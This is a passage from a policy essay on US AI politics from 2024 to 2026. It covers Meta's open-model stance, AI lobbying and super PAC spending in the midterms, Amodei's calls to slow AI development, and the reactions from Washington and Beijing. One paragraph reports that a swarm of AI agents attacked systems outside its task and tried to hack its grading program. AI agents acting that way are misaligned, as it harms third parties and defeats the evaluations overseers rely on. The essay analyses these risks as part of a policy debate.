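The same month, Meta exempted American national security work from the ban. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that government agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir could use Llama. Scale AI was adapting it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses. Clegg also argued that a global open standard for AI would probably emerge "whether the United States engages or not", as had happened with Linux and Android, so it should be American.

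The comparison with Android is imperfect because Google influences how people use Android through its app store and other services. A company that releases model weights keeps much less control, and developers can often switch to another model. Clegg's argument is more convincing as a point about supply. If American companies stopped releasing good open models, people who wanted them would use Chinese ones. The Trump administration took a similar view when it supported open models in its July 2025 Action Plan.

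### Zuckerberg's warnings and Meta's changing policy

A week after the Plan appeared, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence, according to *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025). Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* contrasts this with the 2024 essay and quotes him as saying that Meta would continue "to not open source everything that we do". Although Meta had pressed Washington to support open models, it kept the weights of its own best model, Muse Spark, private when it announced the model in April 2026, as TechCentral.ie reports.

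Zuckerberg returned to the argument in July, when Washington was warning Chinese companies that they could face penalties over alleged theft of American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Meta's Zuckerberg warns against curbs on Chinese AI models* (2026). He told the Financial Times that banning advanced Chinese models was "not an effective solution". *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted the United States to find out where it was behind and fix those problems instead.

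On August 10, Zuckerberg published Meta's long essay *The Future is for Everyone* and released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models that can run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta also said it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) describes the models as the largest American open-source models.

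In the essay, Zuckerberg wrote that export controls on chips had been "successful for slowing the progress of foreign labs" and should continue. He therefore agreed with Anthropic that the United States could affect China's pace. But he also warned that any policy that delayed American releases, "even by a month", could threaten American leadership and let foreign models race ahead. The order Trump had signed in June allowed the government up to 30 days of voluntary early access, about as long as the delay Zuckerberg warned about.

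Zuckerberg supported some government review. He proposed that companies give officials unfinished versions of their models during training, so that the government could prepare for new dangers without delaying a release. He also accepted that if American developers got more than a few months ahead, taking extra time over new risks might be safer. This position uses the China argument more carefully than a general objection to rules does, because the acceptable delay depends on the size of the lead.

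His views on short leads are harder to reconcile with his views on open models. In August 2026 he wrote that even a two-month advantage was "incredibly valuable". In 2024 he defended open releases by saying that sharing any given model "isn't giving away a massive advantage". Both could be true for a company whose models are behind the best, and Nolan notes that Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company two months ahead would give up much of that advantage by publishing its weights.

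Zuckerberg also wanted fewer restrictions on training data and legal protection for distillation, arguing that the United States could not lead in open models without both changes. Anthropic wanted Congress to make clear that distillation attacks were illegal. Both companies presented the policies they wanted as ways to stay ahead of China, though Meta could also benefit from learning from its competitors' stronger models, and Anthropic from preventing competitors from copying its own.

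## Lobbying and election money in 2025 and 2026

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence policy through paid lobbying and the November 2026 midterm elections. The largest AI election fund, Leading the Future, named China in its mission statement. But most of its advertisements did not mention AI, and few seem to have mentioned China.

### Federal lobbying

Organisations that lobby the federal government must report how much they spend and which issues they raise, but not which arguments they use. The reports therefore do not show how often lobbyists cited China.

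Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Their fourth-quarter income from it was 38 percent higher than a year earlier. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025. That figure comes from Issue One, a nonprofit that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, and appears in KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

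The first-quarter figures below are ones that the Tech Oversight Project took from Issue One, and the second-quarter figures are from Issue One itself.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. Andreessen Horowitz's quarterly spending first passed $1 million in the third quarter of 2025. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) puts the firm's total for that quarter at $1.3 million, which also covered lobbying on digital assets and tax. These figures include all of each company's lobbying, so they overstate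 spending on AI, probably by a lot in Meta's case.

These spending figures are also a poor measure of pressure against regulation. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic outspent OpenAI in both quarters and lobbied on issues including export controls and AI safety standards. Nvidia lobbied for "export control reform". Anthropic and Nvidia want opposite policies on chip exports, so some of the growth in lobbying came from companies working against each other.

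The totals also exclude other ways of gaining access. In May 2026 a nonprofit linked to the Information Technology Industry Council flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with executives from Google, Nvidia and other companies. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) notes that Obernolte and Trahan released their draft AI bill four days after the aides returned. But the draft was 269 pages, so its sponsors must have written most of it before the trip. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

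### Leading the Future and Meta's state funds

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it works independently of the candidates. It launched in August 2025 with a planned $100 million. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that it had received $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders by November 2026. It passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic voters and American Mission for Republican voters. OpenAI says it is independent of the network, although its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it.

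The network wants one national set of AI rules in place of state laws. In its launch announcement, quoted by Fortune (2025), it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" and the people who support them. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said at the time that "this is also a race with China", according to CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*. In April 2026, the network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, were still presenting light regulation as crucial to that race, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). They were making the China argument, including its third premise, to reporters and politicians.

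Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which runs advertisements about policy instead of candidates. It began in October 2025 by promoting federal over state regulation. By August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash and was preparing to defend data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), its message was that the United States should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families and communities. This appeal is milder than the one in the launch announcement, presenting leadership as the goal and offering reassurance about local costs.

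Build American AI also paid social media influencers. In *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, accused the group of using undisclosed advertisements on TikTok and Instagram to reach left-of-centre audiences. If the accusation is right, some people heard the industry's case without knowing who had paid for it, which makes it hard to count how often any particular argument appeared.

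Meta set up its own funds for state elections. It funds one super PAC in California, and both Meta and Google support another that is active in the state's legislative races. In Texas, one of Meta's funds spent more than $1.2 million on primaries for the legislature and other state offices, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Meta owns data-centre campuses in Texas, and legislators there plan to take up data centres in 2027. Meta has argued in Washington that state rules threaten American leadership, but its campuses give it a more immediate reason to care who regulates land, water and power in Texas.

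### Public First and Anthropic's money

The Public First network started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Public First wants stronger safeguards and legal protection for whistleblowers, and it wants states to keep their power to regulate AI. Like Leading the Future, it has one super PAC for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

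Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company stipulated that the money could not go towards elections. Dario Amodei separately gave $1 million to the network. By Koltai's figures, Public First Action has passed about $24 million to its super PACs. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot check whose money that was. Even a restricted gift can help a campaign indirectly, because it pays for other work and so frees unrestricted donations for elections.

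### The content of the advertisements

Both networks mostly avoided the subject of AI in their election advertising. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often did not mention it. The Texas Tribune found much the same in most of the advertisements in Texas. Wieder's *'I got crushed'* reported a similar pattern in races across the country.

| Advertisement | Network | Message | Mentions AI |
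|---|---|---|---|
| For Chris Gober, Republican, Texas | Leading the Future | A "MAGA warrior" who supports technology investment to "defeat China" | No |
| For Jessica Steinmann, Republican, Texas | Leading the Future | Will "promote and advance American innovation" and support the police | No |
| For Ben McAdams, Democrat, Utah | Leading the Future | "fought back against MAGA" | No |
| For Carlos De La Cruz, Republican, Texas | Public First | Support for Trump | No |
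| For Colin Allred, Democrat, Texas | Public First | Criticism of Trump | No |
| Against Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | Leading the Future | State AI laws would "crush innovation" | Yes |
| For Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | Public First | He wrote a law to put "real safeguards" on AI | Yes |

The advertisement for Gober is the clearest case of an appeal to China. American Mission spent about $372,000 showing it before the March primary, which Gober won. But the advertisement used only part of the China argument. It presented Gober as wanting to beat China without saying that his backers wanted to override state AI laws. CNN notes that it referred to "promoting American technology investment" and did not mention AI directly.

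Reporters chose these examples, so they are not a representative sample. There seems to be no published count of advertisements that mention China, although researchers have counted other subjects. Trump was mentioned in 55 percent of broadcasts of congressional advertisements, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026). NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found more than $45 million of spending since January on advertisements that mentioned data centres. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns used messages about holding technology companies to account. It found only two Democratic advertisements that mentioned "Big Tech" between 2020 and 2024.

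Mailings and text messages are harder to study than television or online video, and the networks' financial filings are little help. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big had put over 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). If so, the filings do not show who did the work.

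Leading the Future had plenty of money and a ready-made message about China in its founding statement. Campaigns normally test messages before paying to broadcast them, so its consultants would probably have used this one more widely if they had believed that fear of China would turn voters against AI regulation. They may have judged that local voters cared more about Trump and the cost of living, which would make China a weak election message but not necessarily an unpopular one.

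### The Bores race

By Sledge's count, the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a safe seat in Manhattan. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives slightly higher figures for his race, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Other technology donors brought the total above $29 million.

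An early advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", an objection that does not depend on China. Later ones attacked his character by pointing to past support from Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster. One asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" This implies that somebody should be working on AI safety, which is nearly the opposite of warning that safety rules will help China. That warning would perhaps have had little appeal to Manhattan Democrats.

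Bores finished second on June 23 to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly and also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence that voters rejected the law. Public First also can't claim that its message won, because it spent nearly twice as much as its opponent and its candidate still lost.

The election may have mattered more as a warning to other politicians. White, a researcher who tracks the industry's election spending, told KERA News that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI policy, but that the winning side would use its victories as a threat. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI safety bill now knows that doing so could attract $8 million of hostile advertising, and that Lasher supported the same law without becoming a target.

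### The November results

The networks spent much less in the general election. Sledge calculated on October 29 that about 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The final share was probably a little higher. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the South Carolina Senate race, about 6 percent of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races over the cycle.

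Their candidate there, Republican Darline Graham, lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans that either network supported in the closest races also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, but that description leaves out the Republicans Public First supported who also lost.

The side supported by cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by November 4, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). This mainly reflects cryptocurrency's losses, because that industry provided about $170 million of the $250 million. Winning percentages are just as misleading in the other direction, because a fund that spends mostly in safe seats can claim many victories without having persuaded anybody. The main cryptocurrency network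 won all 74 of the races in which its candidate was already the favourite, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping them in important races. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These votes are better evidence of voters' views on AI than any candidate's result, because a candidate can lose for many reasons, including a bad year for the party. They suggest that the prospect of leading the world in AI did not outweigh local objections. But a voter can oppose a nearby data centre and still want the country to build them elsewhere, or can worry about electricity bills without having an opinion on tests for frontier models.

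### Voters' views on China and safety

Polls that find general distrust of AI have the same limitation. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* notes that Americans do not trust the technology, and Koltai writes that the distrust crosses party lines. Someone who distrusts AI might want to slow it down, or might think it even more important that China does not get it first. A pollster would have to put both considerations in one question to find out which, and the wording could easily decide the answer. More people would probably accept a safety test that delayed a new model by a month than a policy described as letting China win, a description that assumes the third premise is true.

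Several candidates supported both goals. Colin Allred, whom Public First supported, said on his website that he wanted to use export controls to win the AI race with China and also to let states keep their AI laws. Steinmann, whom Leading the Future supported, also wanted to keep the United States ahead of China, but by cutting regulations. But Public First also supported Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican who wanted uniform national rules and praised Trump's framework, which would override many of the state laws that Public First wants to keep.

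### The effect on lawmakers

A funded candidate who repeats the China argument may have believed it before receiving the money. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas, told the Texas Tribune that the super PACs' strategy was "to elect kindred spirits", not to convert opponents. If he is right, the fact that candidates agree with their funders is weak evidence that the money changed anyone's mind. The money could still change policy by helping to elect more members of Congress who already agreed with the industry.

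Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told the newspaper that politicians would probably listen to an industry that had spent so much and might be afraid to anger it. That fear could influence even legislators who received no money, and it would not show up in campaign accounts. But it depends on the industry looking able to punish its opponents. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million.

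Democrats also have reasons to resist. In April advocacy groups urged some of them to refuse Leading the Future's support, and by the autumn many Democratic candidates were campaigning against the technology companies. The Tech Oversight Project now argues that returning to "light-touch approaches" would betray their campaign promises. But a Democrat who attacked data centres and billionaires has not necessarily taken a position on the China argument, and could still decide that competition with China is a good reason to weaken a safety bill when it reaches a vote.

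## The September 2026 calls to slow AI development

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) names Sam Altman and Elon Musk among the industry leaders who agreed. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also supported the idea. President Trump rejected it the next day, saying that the United States was leading China. Some of the leaders who supported a slowdown had earlier brought the argument about competition with China to Washington.

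The week had begun with the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). As he left, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared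 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

Both of Amodei's reasons for changing his mind concern the danger of AI rather than new evidence about China. He said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, he thought, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

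He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

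China limits how far the second step can go. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's rule that companies in democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, since those projects could otherwise pull ahead. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He expected Chinese developers either to lose control of their systems or to gain the means to dominate democracies militarily.

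The third step ranges from modest agreements to ambitious ones. Amodei considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible, according to ABC News. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

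The plan depends heavily on the size of the American lead. A lead of several months, the low estimate in Anthropic's May 2026 paper, is too short to provide the extra year or two Amodei wanted. To get that much time, the United States would need either much tighter chip controls or an agreement with Beijing, and he asked for both.

### What changed after January

In January 2026 Amodei had been much more pessimistic about slowing down. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would "simply keep going". He thought the technology was too valuable for them to give up, and that nobody could persuade them to stop without a way to enforce an agreement. In another passage, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it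 at all.

The January passage says little beyond the first premise, which Amodei did not really abandon in September. In both essays he assumed that Chinese developers would carry on if American ones slowed down alone. In January he concluded from this that slowing down would not work, and in September that American companies could slow down only so much. The September conclusion is more reasonable, because developers who are well ahead can slow down a little without losing the race.

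Amodei changed his mind more about diplomacy. In January he could not see how to convince authoritarian governments to stop. A speed limit is a smaller demand, and in September he argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing down somewhat. The comparison with missiles is weak in one respect, because satellites can photograph missile silos, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is using one AI model to improve the next. Amodei acknowledged that verification would be difficult.

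Amodei continued to ask Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also repeated Anthropic's earlier requests about smuggling and data centres abroad. In a second essay on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first.

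Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but sees a contradiction in the September essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet in discussing China he seems to assume that the same systems will obey their governments. This criticism is only partly fair, since Amodei did say that Chinese projects would risk losing control. It applies better to his military scenario, which requires China to build extremely powerful AI quickly and keep it under control.

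Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the plan. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. A general slowdown could help preserve its lead. Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. This argument also challenges the first premise, although American regulation has far less effect on what is profitable in China.

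### OpenAI's new position

Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Chris Lehane published a post calling for mandatory national safety requirements, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). This was a new position for the company. Lehane had signed its submission to the White House in March 2025, and that year he wanted a voluntary federal scheme and relief from state AI laws. OpenAI now promised to keep supporting state laws that strengthened AI safety. Lehane also supported international arrangements for deciding when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities".

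Altman wrote on X that progress should be slower than it could be, because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs, and that slowing down would be worth it. In May 2025 he had asked senators for regulation "that does not slow us down". He now accepted part of the third premise, that safety measures slow American companies, but did not conclude that the companies should avoid them.

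Altman also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". This may not be a rejection of the China argument, because "American competitive pressure" most naturally means competition among American companies, and he did not say whether pressure from China could justify taking more risks. Lehane's support for slowing down under international arrangements is clearer evidence of a change, though it doesn't show what OpenAI would want if China refused to take part.

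OpenAI still held some of the positions it had used the China argument to support in 2025. For example, it was still defending fair use in court. But it said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to the Associated Press. The delay could be costly, although companies also postpone share sales for financial reasons.

### Replies that cited China or speed

Trump played down the calls for his administration to slow AI, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an opinion article for the British site UnHerd.

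Trump did not really answer Amodei, whose plan allowed American companies to slow down only because they were ahead. A better reply would have been that nobody can measure the lead accurately. If officials thought the lead was six months but it was three, a four-month slowdown would put China in front. "Whoever wins AI, wins" suggests a race with a finish line, after which the loser can never catch up. If that is true, even a small risk of losing might be too much. But Trump did not say what the finish line was or how close either country was to it.

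In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that counting the lead in months measures the wrong thing. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. As AI does more of the research, computing power can increasingly replace human researchers, so the country with more of it can run more experiments and make up lost time. Parrack considers ways this could fail, such as China pooling its computing power when American companies cannot, or export controls breaking down. On this view, too, the case for slowing down at home depends on limiting what China can buy.

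Mark Zuckerberg also opposed a coordinated slowdown, but his main reason was market pressure, not the China argument he had made in August.

These exchanges are some evidence that Trump did not oppose slowing AI only because AI companies told him to. He kept his position when the heads of several leading ones told him the opposite, which suggests that he believed the argument himself or had other reasons to dislike regulation. But the industry was still divided, so he could find plenty of people in it who agreed with him. Meta opposed the slowdown, and Leading the Future kept funding opponents of stricter rules until the November election.

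The argument had also lost detail as it spread. Amodei's version depends on the size of the lead, so new evidence can change how much caution he supports. Trump's version leads to the same conclusion whether the lead is two weeks or two years. This makes it easier to repeat, but the people who once promoted it have more trouble taking it back.

### Beijing's response

China's foreign ministry responded on Monday, September 14. Castillo and Chan report that its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. According to Stan, the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony", a harsher remark carried by the state-run newspaper Global Times. Castillo and Chan mention only the foreign ministry's reply.

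The newspaper's coverage was more hostile than the foreign ministry's statement. The newspaper dismissed the essay in an editorial, then published a report quoting three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company is no longer an ordinary company but "strategic infrastructure". These were the views of individual researchers selected by a state newspaper, not official policy.

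Xiang identified a real difficulty in Amodei's plan. Washington and Moscow agreed to limit missiles while the United States kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union, so cooperation and containment can coexist. But the missile treaties let each side keep a deterrent, whereas Amodei wanted China to accept limits on AI while remaining behind. He also would not trade away the chip controls, probably the concession Beijing would value most. China's main reason to agree would have to be fear of AI accidents.

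There were signs of such a fear. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, and Xi Jinping had called for a global framework for AI governance. These statements count against the idea that the Chinese government has no interest in limits. They do not show that China would slow down, because governments often support international rules that they expect to constrain others.

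### The Trump–Xi summit and the White House accord

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Before the summit, economic officials from both countries met in New York to discuss sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. The White House said another round of talks would take place by November.

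The news report *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as having more pomp than substance. It contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said the technology must develop under human control. The White House said the two leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

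The incident channel bans nothing, so it is more modest than even the easiest agreement on Amodei's list. It could still help if an AI system ran out of control across borders, or if one government mistook an accident for an attack. Amodei's essay probably did not prompt the channel, because economic officials were discussing AI risks before the summit and Trump and Xi had planned to talk about AI governance.

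On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026) says in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it created no legally binding rules.

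Amodei later wrote that the accord encouraged steps similar to his own proposal to use outside evaluators. Altman had called that proposal a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would also work with outside evaluators. By the end of November Anthropic had begun doing so. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they do not make it slow down.

Washington acted more forcefully on the part of Amodei's plan aimed at China. The November chip rules on foreign data centres matched one of his requests. Washington took no comparable step on his proposed limits on how fast American companies develop AI.

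### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then get less or pay more. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to develop AI more slowly could break that law even if its only purpose was safety. Amodei said in September that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, according to the Associated Press. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety.

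Within a week, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs will presumably need to show more than several executives expressing the same opinion. Courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law, so the companies take less legal risk by lobbying for a limit on the pace of development than by agreeing on one among themselves.

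In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued leading AI companies, Claims Journal reported. They asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, citing the companies' own warnings about the danger. The US Chamber of Commerce also asked legal experts about the antitrust question that month. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

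In 2021 the trade group CCIA used the China argument to oppose antitrust bills. In 2026 Anthropic wanted relief from antitrust law for the opposite purpose, so that American companies could slow down together. Without that relief, each company must decide alone whether to delay, and one that does may lose customers to an American rival long before a Chinese developer catches up. Competition at home can therefore prevent a slowdown even when the lead over China is large enough to allow one.

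### Whether development slowed

By early December there was little sign that it had. On November 18, *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) described a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco that grew stronger or weaker from week to week, and argued that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. Amodei himself wrote on November 30 that everything was happening faster.

Amodei announced two delays that day. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It would also delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

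Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates the effects of these measures with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures are medians from very wide ranges. Those for the waiting periods assume that the wait applies the whole time AI is taking over its own development.

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next | Adopted by Anthropic as an experiment | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
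| 60- to 90-day wait | Proposed for a federal law | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Announced by Anthropic | 2 to 3 days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |

The six-week delay has little effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Even the proposed legal wait would shorten an American lead by only a few months. If these estimates are roughly right, a safety measure that sounds drastic can have little effect on the race with China, though it may not improve safety much either.

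Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes the second point by comparing Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff. Investors did not seem worried by the delays. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

Amodei's proposed law would also leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas and would not protect companies from lawsuits. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the China argument by claiming that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. To restrain China, Amodei supported three bills on chips and export controls.

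Lifland thinks this relies too much on what the United States can do alone. Making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it was serious, and then negotiate. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. American officials would use the negotiations to find out whether China would build advanced AI regardless, instead of assuming the answer.

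## Would China build advanced AI regardless, and what would its lead mean?

China would almost certainly keep building advanced AI if American developers slowed down. It is doubtful that China would keep building just as fast, since Chinese developers still use American chips and learn from American models. The China argument works against a safety rule only if China's pace would stay about the same.

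### What the Chinese government wants

In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In its five-year plan of March 2026, it promised "extraordinary measures" to support leadership in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

Chinese companies have ambitions of their own. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as two executives who talk about AGI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic on AI that improves itself. By November, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The Chinese government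 could stop these companies but shows little sign of wanting to, which is enough to support the weak claim.

China specialists disagree about whether the government itself is seeking AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that Beijing was not racing towards AGI. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that the leadership had not made it a national priority. They saw no sign of a large state project like the one that built the atomic bomb. Transformer adds that Beijing has not tried to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a serious state-led effort would need. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that matter because many industries use them.

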